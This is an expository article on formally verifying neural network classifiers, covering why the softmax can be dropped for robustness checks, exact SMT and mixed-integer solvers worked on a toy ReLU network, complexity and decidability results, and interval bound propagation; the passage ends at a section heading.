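# Linearity in neural network verification, and why aggregating outputs after the softmax is hard to certify

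## Logits, softmax and the linear test behind a robustness guarantee

Neural network verification is the field of computer science that tries to prove, rather than test, how a trained neural network behaves. A user specifies a set of inputs and a condition on the outputs, and a program called a verifier looks for a proof that every input in the set leads to an output that meets the condition. Researchers first applied verification to networks that control autonomous systems, and later to image classifiers. Since 2020 they have held the annual International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP), in which tools run on common benchmarks.

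The best-known condition to verify for a classifier is that a small change to the input does not change the predicted class. This condition can be written as a few linear inequalities on the logits, the scores that the softmax function converts into probabilities. Most work on verification relies on this, because it allows the softmax to be left out of the problem. The softmax can't be left out in the same way for systems that average probabilities over several networks or add them up over several classes.

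### Layers, logits and softmax

A network computes its output in layers. An *affine layer* takes a vector $x$ and returns $Wx+b$, where training has fixed the matrix of weights $W$ and the vector of biases $b$. Between two affine layers sits an *activation function*, usually one that acts on each number separately. The one that matters most in verification is the rectified linear unit, $\mathrm{ReLU}(u)=\max\{0,u\}$, which keeps a positive number and turns a negative one into zero. Some such function is necessary. Feeding one affine layer straight into another gives

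$$W_2(W_1x+b_1)+b_2=(W_2W_1)x+(W_2b_1+b_2),$$

which is just one affine layer again. Fang and Serra (2026), in *Constraint Learning by Optimizing over Trained Neural Networks*, point out that a network without nonlinear activations is therefore no more expressive than a linear regression, whatever its depth.

A ReLU is linear on each side of zero, so a ReLU network is an affine function of its input as long as no ReLU switches on or off. The formula changes only where one does, which makes the network *piecewise linear*. Fang and Serra work through an example with two inputs and five ReLUs whose output has 12 linear pieces. Five ReLUs have 32 on/off combinations, but five straight lines divide a plane into at most 16 regions, so at least half of the combinations never occur. In deeper networks, the number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of layers, which is a large part of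 why exact verification takes so much computation.

A classifier with $K$ classes ends in an affine layer with $K$ outputs, the *logits* $z_1,\dots,z_K$. A logit is a real-valued score. It can be negative, and the logits need not add up to anything in particular. The predicted class is the one with the largest logit. To read the scores as probabilities, designers append the *softmax*:

$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{k=1}^{K}e^{z_k}}.$$

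Logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Adding 10 to all three logits changes nothing, because the factor $e^{10}$ cancels between numerator and denominator, so only differences between logits carry information. Wei, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification*, work with an equivalent formula that makes this visible:

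$$p_i=\frac{1}{1+\sum_{k\neq i}e^{z_k-z_i}}.$$

With two classes it reduces to the logistic sigmoid, $p_1=1/(1+e^{-(z_1-z_2)})$.

Taking the logarithm of the softmax gives $\log p_i=z_i-\mathrm{LSE}(z)$, where

$$\mathrm{LSE}(z)=\log\sum_{k=1}^{K}e^{z_k}$$

is the *log-sum-exp* of the logits. It behaves like a smoothed maximum, never below the largest logit and never more than $\log K$ above it. For the logits 2, 1 and 0 it is about 2.41. Everything awkward about the softmax sits in this one term, since it mixes all the logits together.

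### Adversarial examples and local robustness

In 2013 Szegedy and colleagues showed that changes to an image too small for a person to notice could make an accurate network misclassify it. An input altered in this way is called an *adversarial example*. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) recount this finding in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* and raise the concern that a car's vision unit could fail to recognise a pedestrian.

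To claim that an input has no adversarial examples nearby, one has to fix what "nearby" means. The usual choice is the *$\ell_\infty$ ball* of radius $\epsilon$ around the input $x_0$:

$$B_\epsilon(x_0)=\{x:\ |x_k-x_{0,k}|\le\epsilon\ \text{ for every coordinate } k\}.$$

The $\ell_\infty$ ball of radius $\epsilon$ around an image $x_0$ is a box in which each pixel may become brighter or darker by at most $\epsilon$, independently of the others. A classifier is *locally robust* at $x_0$ if it predicts the same class for every $x$ in the box. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) instead defines robustness as predicting the true label of $x_0$ throughout the box. The two definitions agree whenever the network classifies $x_0$ correctly.

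This statement is about the class, whereas Cordeiro and colleagues define robustness as a bound $\|f(x_0)-f(x)\|\le\delta$ on the change in the output vector. The two definitions can give different results. If the logits go from $(5,0)$ to $(9,0)$, the class stays the same despite the large change in output. A much smaller change, from $(0.01,0)$ to $(-0.01,0)$, is enough to change the class. The definition based on class is standard for classifiers.

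### Attack and certification

Attacking a network is the way to investigate its robustness with little computation. If the network predicts class $y$ at $x_0$ and $j is a rival class, the *margin* of $y$ over $j$ is $z_y-z_j$. *Verification of Non-Linear Specifications for Neural Networks* (Qin, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2019) describes the standard search. The search starts at a point in the box, computes the gradient of the quantity that should stay negative (here the rival's lead, $z_j-z_y$), takes a step that increases this quantity, moves the point back into the box if it has left, and repeats. For an $\ell_\infty$ ball, moving the point back means clipping each coordinate to its allowed range.

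If the attack finds an input on which the rival outscores the correct class, the property is false, and anyone can confirm this by running the network once on that input. Failing to find one shows very little. The function that the attack maximises has many local peaks, and gradient steps can get stuck on a low one. Qin and colleagues warn that a property may then look satisfied when it is false. In research on defences against adversarial examples, weak attacks led to serious underestimates of how vulnerable networks were.

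*Certification* means proving that a property holds at every point in the box, including points nobody tested. A verifier returns a proof, a counterexample, or "unknown". *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a correct proof or counterexample earned 10 points, an unknown or a timeout earned none, and a wrong result lost 150.

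That scoring reflects how the field ranks soundness and completeness. A *sound* verifier never reports a non-robust input as robust. A *complete* verifier, given enough time, settles every query it accepts. Soundness alone is easy to get, since a program that always returns "unknown" is sound. The useful sound but incomplete tools compute a lower bound on each margin over the box. If the bound is positive, so is the true margin, and the input is robust against that rival. If the bound is zero or negative, the true margin might still be positive, and the tool has to return "unknown" or compute further. A complete verifier has to find the smallest margin exactly, or at least its sign. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) makes this distinction and notes that the exact problem is NP-complete, which means that every known algorithm takes exponential time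 in the worst case.

Completeness covers only the queries that a verifier accepts. In *Formal Verification of Local Robustness of a Classification Algorithm* (2025), the verifier Marabou always reached a verdict on small networks with a single layer of ten ReLU neurons. It may not reach one on networks with smooth activation functions. Completeness also does not guarantee a practical running time. According to *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, complete methods often cannot resolve hard queries within a reasonable compute budget, even after years of progress.

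### Why a final softmax drops out

Take one input and two classes $i$ and $j$. Subtracting the two log-probabilities gives

$$\log p_i-\log p_j=\bigl(z_i-\mathrm{LSE}(z)\bigr)-\bigl(z_j-\mathrm{LSE}(z)\bigr)=z_i-z_j.$$

At each input, the log-sum-exp is the same for every class, so it cancels in the difference $\log p_i-\log p_j=z_i-z_j$, even though its value varies over the box. The logarithm is strictly increasing, so $p_i>p_j$ exactly when $z_i>z_j$. The softmax therefore keeps the order of the logits, and the class with the largest logit also has the largest probability.

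Local robustness at $x_0$ with predicted class $y$ is then the condition

$$z_y(x)-z_j(x)>0\quad\text{for every } x\in B_\epsilon(x_0)\text{ and every } j\neq y.$$

A strict inequality avoids the need for a tie-breaking rule. A handwritten-digit classifier has nine such margins to check for each image.

Fang and Serra drop the softmax for this reason. Their tutorial embeds trained networks in linear optimization models, which can represent ReLUs with yes/no variables but cannot represent an exponential. When the softmax appears only at the last layer, they look for an adversarial input by maximizing the difference between the two classes' softmax inputs. If the maximum is positive, the network input that attains it is an adversarial example. Solving the problem to optimality finds such an example if one exists.

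This substitution preserves the sign of the comparison but not its size. If the logits change from $(2,\,1,\,0)$ to $(2,\,0.5,\,1.9)$, the lead of class 1 over class 2 grows from 1 to 1.5 in logits but shrinks from about 0.42 to about 0.37 in probabilities, because the third class takes a larger share of the total. The size doesn't matter for deciding which class is ahead, but it does matter when a system goes on to do arithmetic with the probabilities.

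Some probability thresholds also reduce to linear conditions. If a network has a single output that passes through a sigmoid $\sigma$, the requirement $\sigma(g)\le d$ is equivalent to $g\le\ln d-\ln(1-d)$, which is linear in the score $g$. For $d=0.9$, the cap on $g$ is about 2.2. This covers a two-class classifier, with $g=z_1-z_2$. With three or more classes, the requirement $p_i\ge t$ becomes $z_i-\mathrm{LSE}(z)\ge\ln t$, where $\mathrm{LSE}(z)=\ln\sum_j e^{z_j}$. The LSE term does not cancel, so this condition is nonlinear in the logits. Checking which class a single classifier predicts avoids the problem because it only compares probabilities that share a denominator, which cancels.

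In practice a verifier can build the margin into the network. If $h$ is the output of the last hidden layer, and $W_y$ and $W_j$ are the rows of the last weight matrix that belong to the two classes, then

$$z_y-z_j=(W_y-W_j)\,h+(b_y-b_j).$$

*Privacy-Preserving Robustness Verification for Neural Networks* (2026) makes this replacement in the last layer, producing a network with a single output whose sign gives the result of the comparison. The certificate in *TorchLean* (2026), a formalization of neural networks in the proof assistant Lean, instead uses a separate range for each logit. If the lowest possible score of $y$ is above the highest possible score of every other class, the predicted class cannot change. This test is sound but stricter than necessary. Suppose $z_y$ ranges over $[1,3]$ and $z_j$ over $[0,2]$. The ranges overlap, so the test fails even if $z_y-z_j$ equals 1 at every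 input.

The proof that softmax preserves order applies to real numbers, but computers round. Urban and Miné (2021), in *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning*, note that even verifiers described as sound and complete usually have those properties only for exact arithmetic. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, give the example of SoftSign, $x/(1+|x|)$, which never decreases on the real numbers. In 32-bit arithmetic, its value falls from 0.9375 at 15 to 0.93749994 at about 15.000003.

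Effects of this size matter only when a margin is close to zero, but verifiers spend much of their effort there. The organisers of VNN-COMP changed their rules in 2026 to deal with such cases. According to Ladner and colleagues, a counterexample must now satisfy the input constraints exactly. If the recomputed outputs miss the required condition by no more than $10^{-4}$, the tool still gets its points, but nobody can use that counterexample to overturn another tool's proof.

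### Three things called "linear"

This literature often uses "linear" to describe three different objects, and much confusion about softmax comes from mixing them up.

"Linear" can describe the pieces of a ReLU network, which is affine on each of finitely many regions. Complete verifiers depend heavily on this structure. When Qin and colleagues surveyed these verifiers in 2019, the methods had been applied only to networks with piecewise-linear activations.

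"Linear" can describe the *bounds that a method uses*. Many verifiers bound each nonlinear operation with one straight line below and another above, then reason about the lines. This works even if the network is not piecewise linear. The VNN-COMP 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, uses such bounds, and its developers list tanh, sigmoid and trigonometric functions among the supported operations.

And it can describe the *property to be proved*. Qin and colleagues write the form that most earlier work had assumed as

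$$c^{\top}z+d\le 0,$$

with fixed numbers $c$ and $d$ and with $z$ the logits. For the rival's lead $z_j-z_y$, the vector $c$ has a $1$ in position $j$, a $-1$ in position $y$ and zeros elsewhere, and $d=0$. Robustness is not the only useful property of this type. One of the oldest benchmarks in the field, ACAS Xu, models an aircraft controller that picks one of five advisories, and one of its properties is that the network must not advise "clear of conflict" when an intruder is directly ahead and closing in. That too is a matter of comparing scores.

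These three kinds of linearity vary independently. A sigmoid network with the ordinary robustness condition has a linear property and no linear pieces. The reverse combination appears in Qin and colleagues, who wanted to prove that a classifier's mistakes stay mild, so that a hamster may pass for a mouse but not for something far removed from it. They gave each wrong label $j$ a distance $d_j$ from the true one and required the expected distance $\sum_j d_j p_j$ to stay below a threshold $\tau$. Multiplying through by the softmax denominator turns this into

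$$\sum_j e^{z_j}(d_j-\tau)\le 0.$$

The network underneath can be made of ReLUs only, and the condition is still a sum of exponentials in the logits.

Whether a property is linear depends on which variables it refers to, and the expected distance is linear in the probabilities. Treating the softmax as the last layer of the network, instead of as part of the property, moves the exponentials into the network but does not remove them. VNN-LIB, the standard language for writing verification queries, more or less forces this choice. The grammar that Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) give in *VNN-LIB 2.0* has sums, differences, products and comparisons but no exponential, so a user who wants to state something about probabilities has to leave the softmax in the network. Sources disagree about how much arithmetic the previous version allowed. Cordeiro and colleagues place it within linear real arithmetic,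 Roy and colleagues credit it with the same operations as the new version, and Ladner and colleagues list linear arithmetic constraints among the things it could not express.

The typical query is much simpler. Roy and colleagues show one whose output condition is just `(<= Y0 Y1)`. A VNN-LIB query describes a counterexample, so the verifier searches for an input at which output 0 is less than or equal to output 1. If none exists, output 0 is always larger. With more than two classes, the query joins several such comparisons with "or", one for each competing class.

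A *decision function* is the function whose sign or largest entry determines the predicted class. In papers, calling a classifier's decision function linear normally means that the margin is linear in the logits, not the pixels. The margin of a ReLU network is only piecewise linear in the input, and verifiers are designed to handle the enormous number of places where it can bend.

### A toy network

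A network small enough to work through by hand helps to show how the methods differ. It has one input $x$, two ReLUs and two classes, with logits

$$z_1=0.6+\mathrm{ReLU}(x),\qquad z_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(x+0.5).$$

The margin of class 1 over class 2 is

$$m(x)=0.6+\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x+0.5),\qquad x\in[-1,1].$$

The interval $[-1,1]$ is the $\ell_\infty$ ball of radius 1 around $x_0=0$. At $x_0$ the logits are 0.6 and 0.5, so class 1 wins with a margin of 0.1, and a softmax would give it probability of about 0.525. At $x=-1$ both ReLUs output 0 and the margin is 0.6. The property $m>0$ is linear in $z_1$ and $z_2$. As a function of $x$, the margin can change slope at $-0.5$ and at $0$, where the ReLUs switch.

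A reader can quickly check by hand whether $m(x)$ stays positive on the whole interval, which makes it easy to compare the true answer with what a verification method can prove.

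## Exact verification with SMT and mixed-integer solvers

The toy network has two ReLUs, $r=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and $s=\mathrm{ReLU}(x+0.5)$, and its margin is $m=0.6+r-s$. Each ReLU is either off (output 0) or on, so there are four cases to check.

| $r$ | $s$ | Inputs in $[-1,1]$ | Margin | Smallest margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | $-1\le x\le -0.5$ | $0.6$ | $0.6$ |
| off | on | $-0.5\le x\le 0$ | $0.1-x$ | $0.1$ |
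| on | on | $0\le x\le 1$ | $0.1$ | $0.1$ |
| on | off | none | – | – |

The combination in the bottom row is infeasible because it would need both $x\ge 0$ and $x\le -0.5$. The true minimum margin on the interval is therefore 0.1. Since this is positive, the network predicts class 1 everywhere on the interval and is locally robust at $x_0=0$ with radius 1.

Within each row, the constraints and the margin are both linear, so finding the smallest margin is a *linear program*, which computers can solve quickly even with many variables. Exact verifiers do the same case analysis on networks with hundreds or thousands of ReLUs, and most of the ingenuity in designing them goes into finding ways to skip cases.

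### The query as a satisfiability problem

*Satisfiability modulo theories* (SMT) is the problem of deciding whether a logical formula built from statements in some branch of mathematics has a solution. Neural network verification usually uses linear real arithmetic, in which the variables are real numbers and the formula joins linear equations and inequalities with "and", "or" and "not".

As in VNN-LIB, the query describes a counterexample. For the toy network it is

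$$-1\le x\le 1,\qquad r=\mathrm{ReLU}(x),\qquad s=\mathrm{ReLU}(x+0.5),\qquad 0.6+r-s\le 0.$$

The final inequality negates the property $m>0$. If the solver finds values that satisfy all the constraints (SAT), the value of $x$ is a counterexample. If it proves that no such values exist (UNSAT), the network is robust.

A ReLU with input $x$ and output $r$ is not linear, but an "or" between linear statements expresses it exactly: either $x\ge 0$ and $r=x$, or $x\le 0$ and $r=0$. A general-purpose SMT solver picks one side of each "or", checks the list of linear constraints, and backtracks when they contradict each other. With $n$ ReLUs, it may have to check $2^n$ lists. *Reluplex* (Katz et al., 2017) reports that this blow-up also happens in practice, which limits the approach to very small networks.

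### How Reluplex searches

Reluplex waits as long as possible before fixing a ReLU as on or off. It extends the *simplex method*, the standard procedure for linear constraints. Simplex keeps a set of equations and, for each variable, a current value, a lower bound and an upper bound. The equations always hold, but a value may temporarily lie outside its bounds.

Each equation expresses one variable in terms of others. Simplex can directly change a variable on the right-hand side, and it then recomputes the variables on the left. To change a variable on the left, it first swaps that variable with one on the right that can still move within its bounds, an operation called a *pivot*. If a left-hand variable is out of bounds and no variable on the right of its equation can move within its own bounds to correct this, the constraints have no solution.

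Reluplex represents each ReLU by two variables, an input $b$ and an output $f$, and temporarily allows them to violate $f=\max\{0,b\}$. When all variables are within their bounds but some pair violates this constraint, the algorithm repairs the pair by changing either $b$ or $f$. The repair may push another variable out of bounds, and simplex then brings it back.

Katz and colleagues use the example network $y=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$. The query is whether some $x\in[0,1]$ gives $y\in[0.5,1]$. The ReLU inputs are $b_1=x$ and $b_2=-x$, and their outputs are $f_1$ and $f_2$.

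1. All variables start at 0, so $y$ is below its lower bound. Reluplex raises it to 0.5.
2. The equation $y=f_1+f_2$ now requires a larger right-hand side, and Reluplex sets $f_1=0.5$.
3. The pair $(b_1,f_1)=(0,0.5)$ violates the ReLU. Reluplex repairs it with $b_1=0.5$.
4. Since $b_1=x$, the input becomes $x=0.5$, and since $b_2=-x$, it follows that $b_2=-0.5$. The output $f_2=0$ is already correct.

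Everything holds, and the answer is SAT with $x=0.5$. The algorithm never had to choose a case.

Repairs can repeat in a cycle, so Reluplex counts them. After repairing or pivoting the same pair five times, a threshold Katz and colleagues found by experiment, it splits the problem into one branch with $b\ge 0$ and another with $b\le 0$. The ReLU is linear in each branch. Each ReLU needs at most one split along a branch, so the search ends, and the algorithm is sound and complete over the real numbers. The implementation uses floating-point arithmetic for speed, and Katz and colleagues acknowledge that it does not guarantee soundness.

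Reluplex also tightens bounds as it runs, which can make splits unnecessary. In the toy query, a counterexample needs $s\ge 0.6+r$, and $r$ is never negative, so $s\ge 0.6$. A ReLU with a positive output must be on, so $s=x+0.5$ and hence $x\ge 0.1+r\ge 0.1$. Then $r$ is on as well, so $r=x$ and the condition becomes $x\ge 0.1+x$. This is impossible, so Reluplex returns UNSAT without splitting.

Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on the 45 ACAS Xu networks, each with 300 ReLUs. They first compared solvers on eight simple queries with known solutions, using a four-hour limit. The SMT solvers CVC4 and Z3 solved none, Yices and MathSat solved two each, and the optimization solver Gurobi solved three. Reluplex solved all eight, taking 93 seconds on the slowest. Splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs was often enough for bound tightening to fix the rest as active or inactive.

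Harder queries still took a long time. One property, on the score of "clear of conflict" when the intruder is distant and slow, was proved for 41 networks, and the solver timed out on four. The 41 proofs took about 110 hours and 1.5 million splits in total. Local robustness proofs can take much longer for a larger box, because it leaves more ReLUs undecided. At one test input, a proof took 6 seconds for radius 0.01 and about four hours for radius 0.1.

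Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, began as a from-scratch re-implementation with its own linear programming engine, according to *Marabou 2.0* (2024). Urban and Miné write that, unlike Reluplex, Marabou can split the input region and not only individual ReLUs, which lets several processors work in parallel, and that it keeps bounds on each neuron as linear expressions in the network's inputs. It verified each ACAS Xu benchmark within an hour, whereas Reluplex had needed more than two days for one of them.

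### One binary variable per ReLU

A *mixed-integer linear program* is a linear program in which some variables may take only whole-number values. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, encode a ReLU with one such variable. Let $t$ be the ReLU's input, with known bounds $l\le t\le u$ where $l<0<u$, and let $y$ be its output. Then $y=\max\{0,t\}$ exactly when some $a\in\{0,1\}$ satisfies

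$$y\ge 0,\qquad y\ge t,\qquad y\le u\,a,\qquad y\le t-l(1-a).$$

The variable $a$ determines whether the unit is on or off. When $a=1$, the rightmost inequality becomes $y\le t$. Together with $y\ge t$, this gives $y=t$, and $y\ge 0$ then requires $t\ge 0$. When $a=0$, the constraints give $y\le 0$. Together with $y\ge 0$, this gives $y=0$, and $y\ge t$ then requires $t\le 0$.

In the toy network, the input of $s$ is $x+0.5$, which ranges over $[-0.5,1.5]$. The encoding becomes

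$$s\ge 0,\qquad s\ge x+0.5,\qquad s\le 1.5\,a,\qquad s\le x+0.5+0.5(1-a).$$

With a similar set of inequalities for $r$, the solver minimizes $0.6+r-s$ and returns 0.1. An SMT query would only have shown that the margin stays positive. To find this minimum, the solver first lets each $a$ take any value between 0 and 1, which yields an ordinary linear program whose optimum can't exceed the true minimum. If that optimum isn't good enough, the solver fixes one switch to 0 and then to 1, and repeats the process on each of the two resulting problems. As Manino and colleagues note, the most effective current tools combine this kind of branching with linear bounds that take less computation.

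Tight bounds $l$ and $u$ can greatly reduce solving time. If $l\ge 0$ or $u\le 0$, the ReLU never switches within the box and needs no binary variable. Tjeng and colleagues compute rough bounds with interval arithmetic, then use linear programming to tighten them only for ReLUs that the rough bounds don't already show to be fixed. On one handwritten-digit classifier, their verifier took 3.5 seconds per image and explored about two branches on average. When they computed the bounds over all possible images instead of the small box around the given one, it averaged 58 seconds and 650 branches.

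Gurobi's poor results in the Reluplex experiments are therefore weak evidence about mixed-integer programming in general. Tjeng and colleagues found their verifier two to three orders of magnitude faster than Reluplex at finding the smallest change that alters a prediction, and they used it on networks with more than 100,000 ReLUs. For one digit classifier and pixel changes of up to 0.1, it found an adversarial example for 4.38% of the test images and proved all the others robust, which an attack alone cannot do.

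They also require the network to consist of piecewise-linear layers and the property to be a combination of linear properties joined by "and" and "or". A comparison of two logits meets these requirements, but Qin and colleagues' limit on the expected distance between labels does not.

### Why the worst case is exponential

A network with 300 ReLUs has $2^{300}$ (about $2\times 10^{90}$) on/off patterns. Reluplex needed about 37,000 splits per network for its 41 proofs, so it avoided checking nearly all of these patterns individually. Complexity theory gives a reason to doubt that any method can always avoid so many.

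Finding a counterexample for a ReLU network is NP-complete. It belongs to NP because anyone can check a proposed counterexample quickly by running the network. It is as hard as anything in NP because ReLU networks can encode logic puzzles, and Katz and colleagues prove this by a reduction from 3-SAT. A 3-SAT puzzle is a list of clauses such as "$A$ or $B$ or not $C$", and the task is to find true/false values that satisfy every clause. With 1 for true and 0 for false, "not $q$" is $1-q$, and a clause becomes

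$$1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-q_1-q_2-q_3),$$

which is 1 if at least one of the three entries is 1, and 0 otherwise. The network adds up the values of its $n$ clauses, and the query asks for an input at which the sum is $n$. A fast algorithm for all such queries would solve 3-SAT quickly too, and nobody has found one in decades of trying.

The network's inputs are real numbers, so the proof also has to keep them from taking values like 0.5. The gadget that Katz and colleagues print for this purpose requires

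$$\mathrm{ReLU}(\epsilon-x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1+\epsilon)\in[0,\epsilon],$$

and it does not work, since at $x=0.5$ the left side is 0, which the condition allows. The result survives with a different gadget. The sum $\mathrm{ReLU}(x-\tfrac12)+\mathrm{ReLU}(\tfrac12-x)$ equals $|x-\tfrac12|$, and requiring it to be $\tfrac12$ leaves only $x=0$ and $x=1$.

*Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) classifies proving that no counterexample exists as coNP-complete. A counterexample is a single input, and no one knows of a general way to make a proof of robustness that short. The difficulty comes entirely from the ReLUs. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) points out that for a purely affine network, each standard verification question is a linear program and can be solved in polynomial time.

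Other exact methods have the same worst case. *Extending Neural Network Verification to a Larger Family of Piece-wise Linear Activation Functions* (Antal, Masara and Ábrahám, 2023) builds on a method that propagates the whole input region through the network as a collection of polyhedra. If a ReLU is on in one part of a polyhedron and off in another, the method splits that polyhedron in two, so the number of polyhedra can grow exponentially with the number of neurons.

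### What an exponential changes

Case splitting works because a ReLU is linear on each side of zero. The exponential function is not linear on any interval, so no finite number of splits can reduce a query with exponentials to linear programs.

A softmax even brings in multiplication. Suppose a model has five classes with logits $u$, $v$, $u+v$, $0$ and $w$, and a query requires $p_4=\tfrac18$. The softmax denominator must then be 8, so $p_1=e^u/8$, $p_2=e^v/8$ and $p_3=e^{u+v}/8$, which means that

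$$p_3=8\,p_1p_2.$$

The model has no ReLUs and the query is linear in the probabilities, but together they encode a product of two unknowns, which linear arithmetic cannot express.

Arithmetic with products is still *decidable*, meaning some algorithm always stops with the correct answer. Tarski proved this for all statements about real numbers built from addition, multiplication and comparison. Deciding these statements takes much longer than deciding linear ones, and the standard procedure can take time doubly exponential in the number of variables. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) cites results by Wurm on the complexity of verifying neural networks. Exact verification with any nonlinear polynomial activation is complete for the class $\exists\mathbb{R}$, which contains every problem equivalent to asking whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. This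 class includes NP, and most researchers believe it is larger. Activations that can reproduce the exponential on some interval make verification at least as hard.

*Tarski's exponential function problem*, open since the 1950s, is whether real arithmetic stays decidable when the exponential function is added to addition and multiplication. Macintyre and Wilkie showed in 1996 that it does if Schanuel's conjecture is true, but no one has proved the conjecture. Roughly, the conjecture rules out unexpected algebraic relations between numbers and their exponentials. This matters because a computer can show that two expressions differ by calculating enough digits, but no number of matching digits proves that they are equal.

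*DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (Isac, Zohar and colleagues, 2023) considers networks that may use ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and the rarely used NLReLU, $\ln(\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+1)$, as activation functions. It proves that verification of such networks is decidable if and only if real arithmetic with the exponential is decidable.

One half of the proof translates networks into formulas. A sigmoid $y=\sigma(x)$, for instance, becomes $(e^x+1)\,y=e^x$. An algorithm for Tarski's problem would therefore also verify networks. The other half builds a logarithm out of activation functions, using the identity

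$$\sigma^{-1}(x)-2\tanh^{-1}(x)+\ln(1+x)=\ln x\qquad(0<x<1).$$

A query that can express logarithms can also express products, through $\ln(ab)=\ln a+\ln b$, and can then express the function $e^{1/(1+x^2)}$. Macintyre and Wilkie also showed that an algorithm for formulas with that function would settle Tarski's problem.

Isac and colleagues proved that verification is decidable if and only if Tarski's question has a positive answer, which is still unknown. As they acknowledge, the half of the proof that builds the logarithm requires NLReLU, so the equivalence does not extend to networks with only ReLUs and sigmoids. The softmax is not among the four functions, but it is easy to translate into a formula, since $p_i\sum_k e^{z_k}=e^{z_i}$. A positive answer to Tarski's question would therefore make softmax queries decidable too. A negative answer would leave open the case of a ReLU network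 with a single softmax at the end.

For local robustness, the open problem also matters less than its reputation suggests, because any undecidability could only affect exact ties, where the smallest margin is zero. For any continuous margin on a closed box, with or without exponentials, a verifier can cut the box into smaller and smaller cells, bound the margin on each cell with interval arithmetic, and evaluate it at the centre. If the smallest margin is positive, the bounds eventually become positive on every cell, and if it is negative, some centre eventually turns out to be a counterexample, so the procedure runs forever only if there is a tie. The practical obstacle is that this is far too slow for images, since cutting each of 784 pixel ranges in half once already produces $2^{784}$ cells.

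### Ways around the exponential

The most direct way to deal with ties is to allow a small error. Gao, Avigad and Clarke (2012), in *δ-Complete Decision Procedures for Satisfiability over the Reals*, define a procedure that takes a tolerance $\delta>0$ and reports either that the query has no solution or that it has one when its constraints allow numerical errors of up to $\delta$. They prove that such procedures exist for bounded problems with functions such as the exponential. *Descriptive Control Theory* (2014) presents the solver dReal, which works this way and produces proofs for its answers.

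A "no solution" answer is an exact proof of robustness, so this approach is sound, but it is incomplete for small margins. In the toy query, written as the single inequality $m(x)\le 0$, the margin never falls below 0.1, so a tolerance of 0.01 must lead to a proof. With a tolerance of 0.2, the procedure may instead report a solution of the loosened query, $m(x)\le 0.2$, although the network has no counterexample.

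Allowing a tolerance also brings the theoretical complexity back down. In a second theorem, Isac and colleagues encode any combination of linear conditions on a network's outputs in a few extra neurons, which reduces the query to whether a single output can reach zero. Earlier work had shown that deciding this up to a fixed error is NP-complete for Lipschitz-continuous activations, such as sigmoids and ReLUs, whose output changes by at most a constant times the change in input. *Iterated Narrow Networks* likewise finds that a robust variant of verification is NP-complete for sigmoid, tanh and the smooth activation GELU. Smooth activations are then no harder than ReLUs in the worst case, although two NP-complete problems can take very different amounts of time in practice.

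Another option is to replace the curve with straight segments, which SMT and mixed-integer solvers can handle with the same case splits they use for ReLUs. If the segments are substituted for the curve, the proof is about a different network, and a "robust" verdict can be wrong for the original. A sound proof has to enclose the curve between segments above and below it, but the solver may then report counterexamples that lie in the gap and do not exist in the real network. More segments narrow the gap but add cases. Designers can avoid the approximation error by training the network with a piecewise-linear function from the start, such as the hard sigmoid, for which Antal and colleagues give an exact algorithm.

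Pulina and Tacchella developed the earliest method that Urban and Miné found for formally verifying neural networks. It divided the range of each sigmoid into intervals and gave an SMT solver linear constraints that enclosed the sigmoid. When the solver returned a counterexample that the real network did not reproduce, the method used finer intervals and tried again. On a network with three hidden neurons, a tenfold gain in precision made the encoding a hundred times larger. Later versions handled networks with up to 20 hidden neurons.

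When the solver's error is confined to one place, adding a linear constraint that excludes it takes less work than refining everywhere. Suppose a query contains $w=e^u$ and the solver, working from a rough enclosure, returns $u=1$ and $w=2$, when the true value of $w$ is about 2.718. The exponential curve never falls below its tangents, so the tangent at $u=1$ gives the constraint $w\ge 2.718\,u$, which holds for every real $u$ and excludes the false solution. If the returned $w$ is too large instead, the solver splits the range of $u$ at 1 and adds a linear upper bound on each side.

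With this approach, a verdict of "robust" is sound because every added constraint is true of the real exponential. Running the network on a proposed counterexample shows whether it is genuine. However, the solver may never terminate if the smallest margin is exactly zero, because it can keep adding constraints forever. If the margin is close to zero, the solver may need too many constraints to finish within any practical time limit.

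## Convex relaxation and bound propagation

Exact solvers compute the smallest margin over the box, while incomplete verifiers compute only a lower bound on it, usually with far less computation. On the toy network, where the smallest margin is 0.1, the crudest method gives a lower bound of $-0.9$, a better one gives $-0.15$, and splitting the input range once raises the bound to 0.1.

### Interval bounds

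The crudest method, *interval bound propagation*, keeps only a lower and an upper bound on each quantity in the network. For an affine output $w^\top h+b$ with $l_k\le h_k\le u_k$, the lower bound uses $l_k$ where the weight $w_k$ is positive and $u_k$ where it is negative. At a ReLU, the verifier applies the ReLU to both ends of the interval. The method takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

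In the toy network, $x$ lies in $[-1,1]$, so $r=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ lies in $[0,1]$ and $s=\mathrm{ReLU}(x+0.5)$ lies in $[0,1.5]$. The margin $m=0.6+r-s$ is therefore at least

$$0.6+0-1.5=-0.9.$$

The verifier has to return "unknown". A margin of $-0.9$ would need $r=0$ and $s=1.5$ at the same input, but $r=0$ requires $x\le 0$ and $s=1.5$ requires $x=1$. Interval arithmetic does not track that both ReLUs depend on the same $x$. In a deep network, it loses such dependencies at every layer, and the intervals can become too wide to be useful.

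### The triangle relaxation

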